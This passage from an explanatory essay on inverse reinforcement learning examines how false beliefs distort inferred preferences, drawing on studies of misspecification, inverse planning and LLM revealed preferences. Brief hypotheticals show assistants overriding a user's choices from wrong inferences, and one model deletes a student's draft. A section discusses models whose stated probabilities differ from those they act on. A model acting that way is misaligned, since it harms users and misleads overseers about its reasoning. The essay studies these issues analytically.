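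If she fixes *L*, how bad humiliation is for the employee, at its correct value of 10, she gets *v* = −3.8 and concludes that the employee dislikes speaking. If she fixes *v* at its correct value of 2, she gets *L* = 300 and concludes that the employee dreads humiliation. Either way, she ends up describing one of the other two employees. The true values, *v* = 2 and *L* = 10, fit the behaviour badly, because someone with those values and an accurate belief would speak at 86 percent of meetings.

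The size of the error follows from the formula. If the employee puts the chance of humiliation at *p*, the fitted values are

*v* − (*p* − 0.02) · *L* with the cost fixed, and *L* · *p* / 0.02 with the value fixed.

Her excess fear takes 5.8 points off the value of speaking, and the observer attributes the whole reduction to dislike of speaking. If the observer instead holds that value fixed, a probability thirty times too high leads her to infer a dread thirty times too great. This second estimate depends heavily on the observer's own figure for a rare event. If the observer had put the true chance at 0.01 instead of 0.02, she would have inferred a dread of 600 instead of 300.

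More meetings of the same kind make the problem worse. The table gives the fitted value of speaking when the cost is fixed at 10, with an approximate 95 percent confidence interval.

| Meetings observed | Times she speaks | Fitted *v* | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | −3.7 | −5.1 to −2.3 |
| 1,000 | 18 | −3.8 | −4.3 to −3.3 |
| 10,000 | 180 | −3.8 | −3.9 to −3.7 |

With more data, the interval narrows around −3.8, although the true value is 2. The extra data doesn't correct the estimate because the employee's false belief makes her more likely to stay silent at every meeting. If her silences were random slips, they would average out.

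A strong initial opinion in the employee's favour does not last long either. A silent meeting has a probability of 0.98 if she dislikes speaking and 0.14 if she has her true values and an accurate belief, so each one multiplies the odds of dislike over her true values by about seven. An observer who began by thinking the true values a thousand times more likely would find dislike the more likely explanation after four silent meetings.

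### An assistant that acts on the result

Suppose the company gives the employee an AI assistant that relies on the fitted dislike of −3.8. The assistant asks the chair to skip her and arranges for a colleague to present her work. She is relieved, because she still thinks speaking would probably end in humiliation.

Before this, she spoke at about one in fifty weekly meetings. Given her values and the true odds, each remark was worth 1.8 points to her, so with the assistant she loses about 1.6 points a year. She also loses her only regular chance to see her colleagues listen politely. If the assistant had persuaded her of the true odds instead, she would have spoken about 43 times a year and gained about 77 points. But it has no reason to mention the odds if it assumes she already knows them.

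An assistant that relied on the fitted dread of 300 might set up an anonymous way for her to comment, which would suit her quite well, since she likes contributing. But it would also advise her badly about risks worth taking. Suppose she is invited to give a talk worth 5 to her before counting the usual 2 percent risk of humiliation. By her own values, the risk lowers that to 5 − 0.2 = 4.8. The assistant subtracts 2 percent of 300, gets 5 − 6 = −1, and declines the invitation for her.

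### Copying a person and helping her

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make a distinction much like Christiano's between predicting people and helping them. A wrong reward function may do little harm when the aim is to imitate someone, if the resulting behaviour is correct, but it matters when the aim is to learn what they want.

A program that simulates office meetings to predict how long they last could use any of the fitted values for the silent employee, because they all reproduce how often she really speaks, at about 2 percent of meetings. The predictions fail when something changes, as in the two tests described earlier. The fitted dislike wrongly predicts that she will stay quiet when humiliation is impossible, though the fitted dread gets this case right. Both wrongly predict that learning the true odds will not change her behaviour,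 because both were fitted on the assumption that she already believed those odds.

Rawat and Rust give an extreme example of a reward function that fits behaviour well but predicts it badly. An observer can define the reward for each action as the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. This reproduces the observed behaviour perfectly, but it can give wrong predictions when the consequences of the actions change.

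A demonstration meant to teach a machine has the same weakness. Meaning Labs, in a note on cooperative IRL, imagines a person who makes coffee to please the boss. A robot cannot observe what the person believes about the boss, so it may conclude that the person wants coffee made. That conclusion may be good enough if the robot only has to make coffee in the same office, but it would serve the person poorly if the boss had never cared about coffee.

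### Which mistakes the standard models tolerate

A model of behaviour is misspecified when people do not behave as it assumes. Skalse and Abate asked exactly how much misspecification IRL can tolerate. They suppose that an observer with unlimited data finds a reward function that would produce the observed policy if her model were correct. They then ask whether this reward function agrees with the true one about which policies are best or, more strictly, about the ranking of all policies.

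How much error inverse reinforcement learning can tolerate depends on the model of choice the observer assumes. One common model assumes that people always act optimally, and Skalse and Abate prove that it is not robust to any misspecification. An observer who uses the softmax model still identifies the best policy if the real agent takes every action with some positive probability and takes the best actions most often. She gets the whole ranking of policies right only if her model is wrong at most about β, the agent's sensitivity to value. A third standard model assumes that people maximise reward while keeping their behaviour as random as possible. An observer who uses it gets the ranking right only if it is wrong at most about the weight on randomness.

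In the running example, the condition for the softmax model separates fears that reverse the observer's conclusion from fears that don't. If the employee put the chance of humiliation at 0.05, she would still speak at most meetings. With the cost fixed, the observer would fit *v* = 1.7, which is a little too low, but would still conclude that she is better off speaking. Once her estimate passes 0.2, silence becomes her usual choice and the observer's conclusion reverses. Her estimate of 0.6 is far above that threshold.

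These results assume that the observer has the right world model. Skalse and Abate also prove that if an agent plans with different transition probabilities or a different discount factor from the observer's, none of the standard models can guarantee that the fitted reward function gives even the right optimal policy. They note that their test is strict because the fitted reward function has to agree exactly with the true one. They expected nearly correct probabilities to give a nearly correct answer.

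### How large the errors can be

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced the earlier yes-or-no test with a distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies alike, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if the rankings are unrelated. They found that if the transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, nobody can guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true reward functions is below 0.5. They proved the same for the discount factor, which matters because estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely.

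One of their examples shows why. A person walks on a grid whose floor she believes is slippery, so that a step to the right is equally likely to take her straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. The observer believes the floor is firm. Suppose one reward function gives 1 point for any move to the right, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right. On a slippery floor, a step to the right is worth 1 on average under both. If moves to the left earn the negatives of these points, she behaves identically whichever reward function she has. On a firm floor she cannot move diagonally, so the first reward function favours going right and the second favours going left. The observer cannot tell from her behaviour which is correct, and because the two are opposites on a firm floor, any single answer must be at least 0.5 away from one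 of them.

The silent employee could have a counterpart of this kind. She estimates a 0.6 probability that speaking leads to humiliation, worth −8 to her overall, and a 0.4 probability that it leads to polite attention, worth 2, so she values speaking at −4. Someone with the same beliefs who enjoyed humiliation (worth 2) and hated polite attention (worth −13) would also value speaking at −4. At the true odds, speaking is worth 1.8 to the employee and −12.7 to the counterpart.

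Almost nobody has such tastes, which is the main limit on the result. A guarantee that must cover every pair of reward functions fails if it fails for a single strange pair. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that an observer might avoid the problem if she could safely exclude such pairs without also excluding the true reward function. But the observer who fixed the employee's cost at 10 used only ordinary values and still got the sign of *v* wrong, because the employee's belief was so inaccurate.

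Skalse and Abate also prove that under any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, such as softmax, two nearly identical policies can come from opposite reward functions. Under softmax, an employee who valued speaking at 0.01 would speak at 50.25 percent of meetings, and one who valued it at −0.01 would speak at 49.75 percent, so a tiny error in the observed rate could make an observer confuse them. The distance between their reward functions is 1, the maximum, because the measure ignores how much is at stake. Even so, neither employee would lose much by her own values if someone mistook her for the other.

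Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) had earlier reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they too found a bad worst case. For any set of actions chosen from a continuous range, one can invent a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose true reward function is far from the fitted one. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person would have to deviate from the model at precisely the actions the observer happened to see.

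They then proved a bound under an extra condition. Roughly, when a reward changes steadily in one direction, an action that has become less attractive must not become attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. If θ* stands for the true numbers in the reward function and θ̃ for the fitted ones, then

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2 / *c*) · D,

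where *c* measures how strongly the condition holds and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the person's behaviour departs from the model's prediction for the true reward function. When the person's only fault is a false world model, D in turn is at most proportional to the largest error in its probabilities. The constant of proportionality contains 1 / (1 − γ)², however, which is 10,000 when γ is 0.99, so the bound can be too loose to reassure anyone who studies long-term plans.

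In simulations, Hong and colleagues found that moderate errors in the model of a person caused only moderate errors in the inferred preferences. Some of their simulated people crossed a grid on which 30 percent of moves went astray, and underestimated that risk. They also asked ten people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a craft down to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer who assumed they were skilled pilots could easily misjudge where they wanted to land. As the researchers changed their model from a near-perfect pilot towards how these people flew, its estimate of the pad's position improved, with no sign that a small remaining error in the model ruined the estimate.

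Skalse and Abate object that the numerical distance between two reward functions is a poor measure of error. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing how policies rank, and two reward functions with nearly equal numbers can rank policies in opposite orders. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, and that nobody knows how often the extra condition holds. These objections are fair if the bound is meant as a general guarantee. The experiments still support using better models of people, since their errors came from ordinary misjudgements rather than invented worst cases. But a bound proportional to the error offers little protection in the case of the employee with the false belief, because the model predicts that she will speak at 86 percent of meetings and she speaks at 2 percent.

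Later work has mostly refined this picture. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies misspecification together with the problem that several reward functions can fit the same behaviour, and concludes that nobody can realistically eliminate either, except perhaps in very narrow domains. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers experts who are slightly mistaken about their task, or more erratic than the observer assumes, and whose behaviour a nearby reward function would explain. The expert's shortfall then grows roughly with the square of the mismatch. A reward function that explains the silent employee's behaviour is not nearby, since it replaces a value of 2 with −3.8.

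An observer's mistake about a person's initial beliefs can also matter less over time if that person is learning. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) simulates a demonstrator who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, and an observer who is wrong about how uncertain the demonstrator was at the start. The observer's errors are largest early on and generally shrink as the demonstrator gathers experience, because her initial opinions then have less effect on her choices. The preferences of the newcomers who kept returning to the restaurant would therefore be fairly easy to infer. But the employee who never speaks gets no new evidence, so her initial opinion governs her behaviour at every meeting.

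### When a false belief helps the observer

An observer who knows about a person's mistake can sometimes learn more from her than from someone who makes none. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, showed this by simulating people with known reward functions and biases and checking how well an observer could recover the rewards. Some of the simulated people held false beliefs, for example overestimating the chance of good outcomes or their own control over events. In small, randomly generated decision problems, every kind of bias tried except one could make behaviour more informative than perfectly rational behaviour, if the observer modelled the bias correctly. The exception distorted how people felt gains and losses.

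Rational people with different values often do the same thing. In one grid-world example, a rational person next to a dangerous hole moves away from it whichever of two rewards she prefers, while an optimist risks falling in to reach the one she values more. Chan and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated driving task with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned far ahead behaved alike under all four, so an observer learned almost nothing about which one they had. Shortsighted drivers tried to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so their behaviour revealed more about their values.

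Fear can have this effect too. Two employees might both value speaking at 2 points, but one would lose 5 points if humiliated and the other would lose 10.

| Cost of humiliation | Speaks, if she puts the risk at 0.02 | Speaks, if she puts the risk at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87% | 27% |
| 10 | 86% | 2% |

If their beliefs are accurate, the two are almost impossible to tell apart, because humiliation is too rare to affect their choices much. If they overestimate the risk, a few months of meetings would distinguish them. But to infer their costs correctly, the observer has to know that they put the chance of humiliation at 0.6. If she assumes they put it at 0.02 and fixes *v* at 2, she will infer costs of 150 and 300.

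Chan and colleagues found that ignoring a bias harmed the inference of people's preferences far more than the bias itself did. An observer who wrongly treated biased people as rational apart from random slips sometimes did worse than if she had ignored their behaviour and kept her initial guess. If most people in the silent employee's office liked contributing, a colleague who had never watched her and assumed she did too would be closer to the truth than one who had fitted a reward function to her behaviour in a thousand meetings.

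In these simulations the researchers supplied the correct model of each bias, but they note that real people have a mixture of biases, some still undiscovered. They also found that an observer who identified the right kind of bias but misjudged its strength often did much better than one who ignored it. Suppose an observer realises that the silent employee exaggerates the risk, but guesses that she puts it at 0.4 when she actually puts it at 0.6. With the value of speaking fixed at 2, the observer infers a cost of 15, much closer to the true 10 than 300 is, and correctly concludes that the employee would be better off speaking. With the cost fixed at 10, the observer infers that speaking is worth 0 apart from the risk. That is closer to the true 2 than −3.8 is, but it still implies that silence would be slightly better for the employee at the true odds.

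## Methods that infer beliefs and values together

An observer who doesn't know what the silent employee believes can infer her beliefs and values together. The observer then doesn't have to assume that the employee knows the odds, but different combinations of beliefs and values can predict the same silence. To choose among them, the observer needs something more, such as an assumption about which beliefs are common, the employee's behaviour in a task where her goal is obvious, or her own answer to a question.

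### Simulating many possible people

In 2009 the cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum described a general way to do this, known as Bayesian inverse planning. Planning starts from beliefs and goals and works out what to do. To go the other way, an observer imagines many possible people, each with her own beliefs and values, and simulates what each would do. She then gives more weight to those whose simulated actions match what she saw. By Bayes' rule, the weight of a possible person θ is

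P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) · P(θ),

where P(θ) is how plausible the observer found that person beforehand, and ∝ means that she rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. In 2011 Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum used the method to infer beliefs and desires jointly.

Suppose an observer thinks an employee could be one of four types. Three are the familiar ones, and the fourth likes speaking, knows the true odds and has no unusual dread of humiliation. The observer starts by giving each type a weight of 25 percent. She then watches the employee stay silent in three meetings, then contribute once when comments are anonymous, and finally speak once after learning and accepting the true odds.

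| Possible employee | After three silent meetings | After one anonymous comment | After she learns the odds and speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | 33.3% | 49.3% | 97.6% |
| Dislike of speaking | 33.3% | 1.2% | 0.05% |
| Accurate belief and great dread | 33.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% |
| Accurate belief, likes speaking, ordinary dread | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

After three silent meetings, an observer can almost rule out the fourth employee, who would usually have spoken. No number of silent meetings would help her tell the others apart. If she started out thinking dislike nine times as likely as a false belief, she would still think so. But she would at least know that she was relying on her starting opinion, whereas standard IRL would have given her a narrow confidence interval around the wrong value.

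### The closed Noodle Shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, applied inverse planning to people who may hold false beliefs and may also give in to temptation. Five properties define each possible person:

- *p*(*s*), her initial belief about the state of the world, such as which restaurants are open
- *U*, her utility function, which gives the value of each outcome to her
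- *Y*, her type, which settles whether she discounts the future and whether she foresees the effects of doing so
- *k*, how steeply she discounts
- α, how reliably she picks the option that seems best to her, which plays the same part as β in the softmax rule

When she observes something, *o*, she updates her belief by Bayes' rule:

*p*(*s* | *o*) ∝ *p*(*s*) · *p*(*o* | *s*).

Her reasoning about evidence is therefore sound, and any false belief comes from where she started or from what she has not yet seen.

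She discounts hyperbolically, dividing the value of an outcome *d* steps away by 1 + *k* · *d*. This can make her change her mind as time passes. With *k* = 1 and steps of a day, $100 today is worth 100 to her and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so she takes the $100. If both payments are thirty days further off, they are worth 100/31 = 3.23 and 110/32 = 3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger one. But when the thirtieth day comes, she takes the $100. Evans and colleagues call a person Naive if she doesn't foresee such reversals and Sophisticated if she does.

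The agent chooses by the softmax rule. To calculate an action's expected utility, she adds its discounted utility to the expected utility of what she predicts she will do next, then averages this sum over the states she thinks possible. A Naive agent wrongly predicts what she will do next.

The observer applies Bayes' rule to all five properties at once. Evans and colleagues started with uniform priors, under which every value between a property's lower and upper limits is equally likely.

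The examples take place on a small map with a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two branches of a Donut Store. Alice takes the shortest route towards the Vegetarian Cafe, but she passes a Donut Store on the way and eats a doughnut there instead. If she had only wanted a doughnut, she would have gone to the other branch, which was nearer her starting point. The program infers that she either acts very erratically or is Naive. If she is Naive, she must value the cafe more than doughnuts, since she set off for it, but not by enough to resist them up close.

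Beth goes to the Vegetarian Cafe by a longer route. She may be Sophisticated and avoiding the Donut Store because she knows she would give in. But if the Noodle Shop is closed and Beth may not have known this, she may instead have wanted noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the cafe. The program therefore links two unknowns, whether Beth believed the shop was open and how much she likes noodles. If she was nearly sure it was open, her route makes most sense if she likes noodles a lot, but if she thought it was closed, her route gives no information about whether she likes them. An observer who assumed Beth knew the shop's hours would have to explain the detour in some other way.

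### How people explain the same routes

Alice and Beth are simulated, so they cannot be asked what they wanted. Evans and colleagues compared the program's inferences with those of human judges, assuming that people are good at inferring one another's preferences in familiar settings.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's or Beth's route. They knew that the character had accurate beliefs, and they had already seen two episodes that suggested she preferred the Vegetarian Cafe. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3, and rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth. Explanations such as wanting variety or liking a long walk got lower ratings.

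In the second experiment, people saw no earlier episodes and did not know whether the character's beliefs were accurate. Thirty-one people explained Alice's route in their own words, and 40 explained Beth's. The researchers sorted these explanations into categories that the program could represent. For example, "She thought the Noodle Shop was open" became a probability above 0.85 that it was open. The program and the human judges agreed on the three best explanations of each route. Both favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation. Temptation fits the routes only if the two foods' values fall within a narrow range.

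In the third experiment, 50 people saw three episodes, including Beth's detour, in which the character ate at the Donut Store twice and the Vegetarian Cafe once. Although the character had chosen doughnuts more often, 54 percent of the participants inferred that she preferred the Vegetarian Cafe, and the program assigned this a 59 percent probability. A program that left out temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the detour as noise.

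The 54 percent is weak evidence that people lean towards the cafe, because the 7-point margin of error includes an even split. It is better evidence that many people do not just count choices. The experiments also cannot show that either the judges or the program were right, because the only standard is agreement between them. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority.

The method works only if the programmer has listed the kinds of error the person makes. If Beth took the long way round because she feared a dog, no combination of the five properties would describe her, and the program would attribute her route to temptation, a preference for noodles, or noise. A language model could propose more beliefs to include, but the program would still need a prior for each one and a simulation of what someone who held it would do.

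Simulation also takes a lot of computation. Evans and colleagues allow each continuous property a limited number of values and check every combination. Five properties with ten values each would require 100,000 simulated people, and a sixth would raise that to a million. Each simulated person has to plan ahead while uncertain about the world. This is manageable for four restaurants on a small map but not for most of what people do.

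### Learning what someone thinks her actions do

Beth was wrong about a fact, but people can also be wrong about what their own actions lead to. The silent employee, for example, is wrong about what happens when she speaks. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer such errors by first watching people do tasks with known goals.

Standard IRL fixes the transition probabilities and looks for the reward function. Reddy and colleagues do the reverse in a training stage. They set the task, so they know the reward function, and they look for the transition probabilities that make the person's actions most likely under the softmax rule. They then use those probabilities in place of the true ones when the person pursues a goal the researchers don't know.

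A single training task isn't enough to work out what someone believes about the effects of her actions. If someone trying to reach the top corner of a grid keeps pressing "left", she might believe that "left" moves her up, or that any button takes her straight to the corner from anywhere. The second belief would make every action look sensible. But if she presses different buttons when asked to reach the bottom corner, she is unlikely to believe that every button leads to the top. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different goals. They can also rule out beliefs in which the person expects a result that no available action would really produce.

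They tested the method on a simulated person crossing a seven-by-seven grid with mislabelled buttons. Any of the 49 squares could be the target, and the program was trained on 1,000 attempts for each training target. It recovered the person's beliefs well when the labels were scrambled in the same way everywhere, and less easily when the scrambling varied from square to square. An IRL program that used the recovered beliefs learned accurate rewards, while one that used the buttons' true effects did not. A version of an earlier algorithm by Michael Herman and colleagues, which estimates rewards and beliefs at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

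In another simulation, the person thought that a moving object would stop as soon as she stopped pushing it. The program correctly inferred that she did not believe in inertia.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, in which Hong and colleagues also found that players misjudge gravity. Each player made five unassisted attempts at each of nine landing sites. Their actions would have made most sense in a slower version of the game. Reddy and colleagues built an assistant that worked out where a player's action would have taken the craft in that slower version, then chose the action that would take it there in the real game. Players crashed significantly less often with the assistant's help. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

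Reddy and colleagues take this as support for the beliefs they inferred, since nobody can observe a player's beliefs directly. The inference is reasonable but not secure. The assistant cut the craft's average speed by 30 percent, which might help any novice, whatever their beliefs. People who know how fast the game runs but can't react in time would also play as if it were slower, and a program that looks only for false beliefs would count their slow reactions as a false belief.

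The method also assumes that the person's beliefs don't change and that the researcher knows the real dynamics and the training goals. It needs a lot of computation because each training task requires its own estimates of how good every action seems to the person, and these must at least approximately fit her inferred beliefs in every state. In the tasks with continuous movement, Reddy and colleagues could fit at most seven numbers describing the person's beliefs about the dynamics. For Lunar Lander, they compared 100 randomly chosen settings of the game's physics.

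Training tasks are much harder to find when the behaviour involves fear. A game designer knows that players want to land the craft, but the employee's colleagues don't know how much she minds humiliation. If they correctly put the value of speaking at 2 but put the disutility of humiliation at 20 instead of 10, they will infer from her silence that she thinks the risk is 0.3, when she actually thinks it is 0.6.

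### A prior on how much the person knows

Without training tasks, an observer has to infer the reward function and the beliefs from the same behaviour. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a prior that favours accurate beliefs. Their program looks for the reward function and the internal model P̂ that maximise the average of

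log π(*a* | *s*) + λ · log P̂(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)

over the recorded steps. The first term measures how well the pair predicts the person's actions, and the second measures how well P̂ predicts what followed them. The number λ represents how accurate the observer thinks the person's beliefs are. Without the second term, the program can't tell a person who values an outcome highly from one who is too optimistic about reaching it.

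They illustrate this with a simulated expert who walks to the top right corner of a five-by-five grid and cannot move diagonally. With λ = 0.001, the program spread the estimated reward over squares far from the corner and inferred that the expert believed she could make diagonal moves, most of them towards the goal. With λ at 0.5 or 10, it concentrated the reward near the corner and inferred fewer of these false beliefs. This expert knew the rules, so a prior that favours accurate beliefs was bound to help.

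The same prior can make an observer miss a person's false belief. Suppose the observer has records of 100 remarks by all the staff, two of which people laughed at. A belief that the risk of being laughed at is 0.02 fits those records e⁸¹ times better than a belief that it is 0.6, and λ multiplies the exponent.

| λ | Odds that the prior gives in favour of the accurate belief |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.08 to 1 |
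| 0.05 | 57 to 1 |
| 0.5 | More than 10¹⁷ to 1 |

With λ at 0.5, the observer would never conclude that the silent employee exaggerates the risk. Her silence is no evidence against the prior, because dislike with an accurate belief predicts it equally well. With λ at 0.001, the observer accepts that her belief may be false but has almost no reason to prefer that explanation to dislike.

In its basic form, Wei and colleagues' prior scores the expert's beliefs only on what followed her own actions. The employee speaks about twice in 100 meetings. If both remarks go well, the accurate belief makes that result six times as likely as the mistaken one does, but with λ = 0.5 the prior favours the accurate belief by only about 2.5 to 1. People leave few records of what they avoid, so this form of the prior is least informative about the beliefs most likely to be wrong.

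Wei and colleagues mainly wanted algorithms that perform well from limited data. In nine tests with simulated walking and running robots, theirs beat the alternatives in six and came close to the best in two more. But training was unstable. The program has to alternate between planning, adjusting the reward function and adjusting the beliefs, and its performance could swing between near-optimal and mediocre as it did so. The robots' demonstrations also came from competent controllers. Wei and colleagues leave for future work which priors would suit people with biased beliefs.

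### Learning the biases from data

All these methods require the researcher to specify in advance what kind of mistake a person might make. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, asked whether a program could learn the kind of mistake too. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A program that attributed the missed deadline to impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

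Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the planner, the process that turns a reward function into behaviour. Any behaviour fits any reward function if the planner is unrestricted, so they assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. They also assumed either that the researcher knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. When some goals are known, their method learns the planner from those tasks and uses it to infer the reward function in the rest. Otherwise, it first trains the network to plan optimally, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

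Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated people who crossed grids where a step sometimes went in the wrong direction. "Overconfident" people underestimated the risk of slipping, while "underconfident" people overestimated it and made long detours around unlikely dangers. Others were shortsighted or discounted hyperbolically. The researchers measured how much of the maximum reward someone would get by planning perfectly with the inferred reward function. All the programs in the table used the same kind of network.

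| Simulated person | Assumes optimal choice | Assumes softmax choice | Learns planner, some goals known | Learns planner, no goals known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 kinds | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% |
| Underconfident | 88.0% | 74.7% | 86.7% | 88.5% |
| Overconfident, with random errors | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% |
| Underconfident, with random errors | 86.7% | 91.3% | 91.2% | 92.4% |

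Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming the wrong one, mostly because it worked whether or not people made random errors. It made little difference for the underconfident people, who most resemble someone with an exaggerated fear. Even the program that assumed optimal choice did well with them, probably because they eventually reached the best square, however long the detour, and identifying that square was enough for a good score. The silent employee almost never reaches the outcome she wants, so it would be harder for a similar program to infer that outcome from her behaviour.

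Using the network instead of an exact planner also lowered the reward, from 98 percent of the maximum to about 87 percent when the simulated person was optimal. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning biases, at least until networks get better at planning. The exact planner, however, led to only 9 percent of the maximum when the simulated person followed the softmax rule.

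In one of their checks, they skipped the step that first trains the network to plan optimally. The program then predicted an optimal person's moves on new grids correctly 72 percent of the time, up from 64 percent with that step, but the reward function it inferred led to only 3 percent of the maximum reward. With the exact planner, only 26 percent of the predicted moves were correct, but the inferred reward function led to 98 percent of the maximum reward. Several moves are often equally good, which lowers the accuracy of even a sound model, but the result still fits Christiano's warning that a program can predict a person well without learning what she wants.

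The program needed 8,000 demonstrations, and none came from a real person. The assumption that people plan the same way across tasks is also strong, since someone may accurately judge the risks of driving but misjudge those of speaking in meetings.

### Asking about beliefs first

Manski advised measuring people's expectations by asking them for probabilities, so that only their values have to be inferred from their choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They described a patient to a model and asked how likely the patient was to have a certain illness. In a separate conversation, they gave the same description and asked the model to diagnose the illness, rule it out, or defer.

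They then looked for the costs that best explained the decisions. Let *p* be the stated probability of illness, and let *c*_FP, *c*_FN and *c*_defer be the costs of a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral. The expected costs are

diagnose: (1 − *p*) · *c*_FP; rule out: *p* · *c*_FN; defer: *c*_defer.

For example, if a false alarm has a loss of 1, a missed illness 4 and a deferral 0.5, the decision with the lowest expected loss is to rule the illness out when *p* is below 0.125, to diagnose it when *p* is above 0.5, and to defer in between. Yamin and colleagues assumed softmax choice and fitted the losses by maximum likelihood. Only the ratios between the losses are meaningful, since multiplying all of them by ten and making choices ten times noisier would leave behaviour unchanged.

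This method takes far less computation than inverse planning, because the program doesn't have to simulate a planner or search through possible beliefs. It fits three numbers, and each case requires two questions. But it relies on the stated probabilities being the ones that guide the decisions, and on the costs being the same for every patient.

Yamin and colleagues tested three models from 2025, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort, on four medical problems: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. They also asked each model what costs it would use. The table shows the share of decisions that were optimal given the stated probabilities and either the reported or the fitted costs.

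| Model | Costs that the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Costs fitted after its own stated probability was added to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models' stated priorities predicted their decisions poorly, and often exaggerated the cost of a missed illness relative to a false alarm. The fitted costs have an advantage in this comparison because they are chosen to match the decisions. In some cases they also describe a very simple habit. When the question gave no probability, some models nearly always deferred, which any very low cost of deferral can explain.

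When Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use, the fitted costs usually moved in the right direction, but they often undershot or overshot the target, and sometimes moved the wrong way. Giving the models the correct probabilities changed more than their beliefs, because they then also acted as if deferring cost more. Predictions of the benefit that corrected the probabilities but kept the old fitted costs therefore failed, with a correlation of −0.26 between predicted and actual benefit. Refitting the costs raised the correlation to 0.75.

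The corrections in field experiments could likewise change people's values as well as their beliefs.

### Are stated probabilities the ones acted on?

A model, like a person, might state one probability and act on another. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) derived two tests for this that do not require knowing the agent's values.

The first test checks whether the decisions contain information that the stated probabilities leave out. If, among patients given a 30 percent chance of illness, those the model diagnosed as ill turn out to be ill more often than those it diagnosed as healthy, the model had information about them that its stated probability did not reflect. The second test checks whether decisions shift steadily towards actions that are better when the patient is ill as the stated probability of illness rises. An agent that passes both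 tests behaves like some nearly rational decision maker who believes the stated probabilities.

The models in the medical tasks did not fully pass. Their decisions revealed information about the patients that their stated probabilities lacked, though the gap was small for the strongest models.

Passing both tests would still not prove that the stated probabilities are the ones the agent acts on. Suppose an agent diagnoses an illness whenever the probability it acts on is above 0.2, but always states half of that probability. Its stated probabilities contain the same information, and higher ones go with diagnosing, so it passes. An observer who trusts them sees it diagnose whenever *p* is above 0.1, and infers that it considers a missed illness nine times as bad as a false alarm, when it actually considers it four times as bad. This is the old trade-off between belief and value, which the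 tests can't remove because they assume nothing about values.

The checks in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* have the same limit. Random errors that shifted the stated probabilities by about 10 percent changed the fitted cost ratios by at most 2.5 percent, and averaging five answers to each question changed the ratios by less than 2 percent. These results suggest that noise has little effect on the ratios, but neither check would detect a consistent exaggeration in the stated probabilities.

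Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, do not treat any single answer as the belief. They assume that one hidden number, *z*, lies behind everything a model says and does about a given case, and infer it from many answers. For a yes-or-no decision *j* they assume

logit P(yes) = α_*j* + β_*j* · logit(*z*),

where logit(*x*) stands for ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)). They asked for 16 different judgements and decisions about each of 500 cases, which makes 8,000 questions per model in each of three settings: screening for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments.

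For the most capable models, the hidden number inferred from one kind of answer predicted the other kind well. When Smolin and Wilder compared pairs of cases, the predictions ranked them correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. Stated probabilities measured the hidden number fairly well, especially in capable models. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions.

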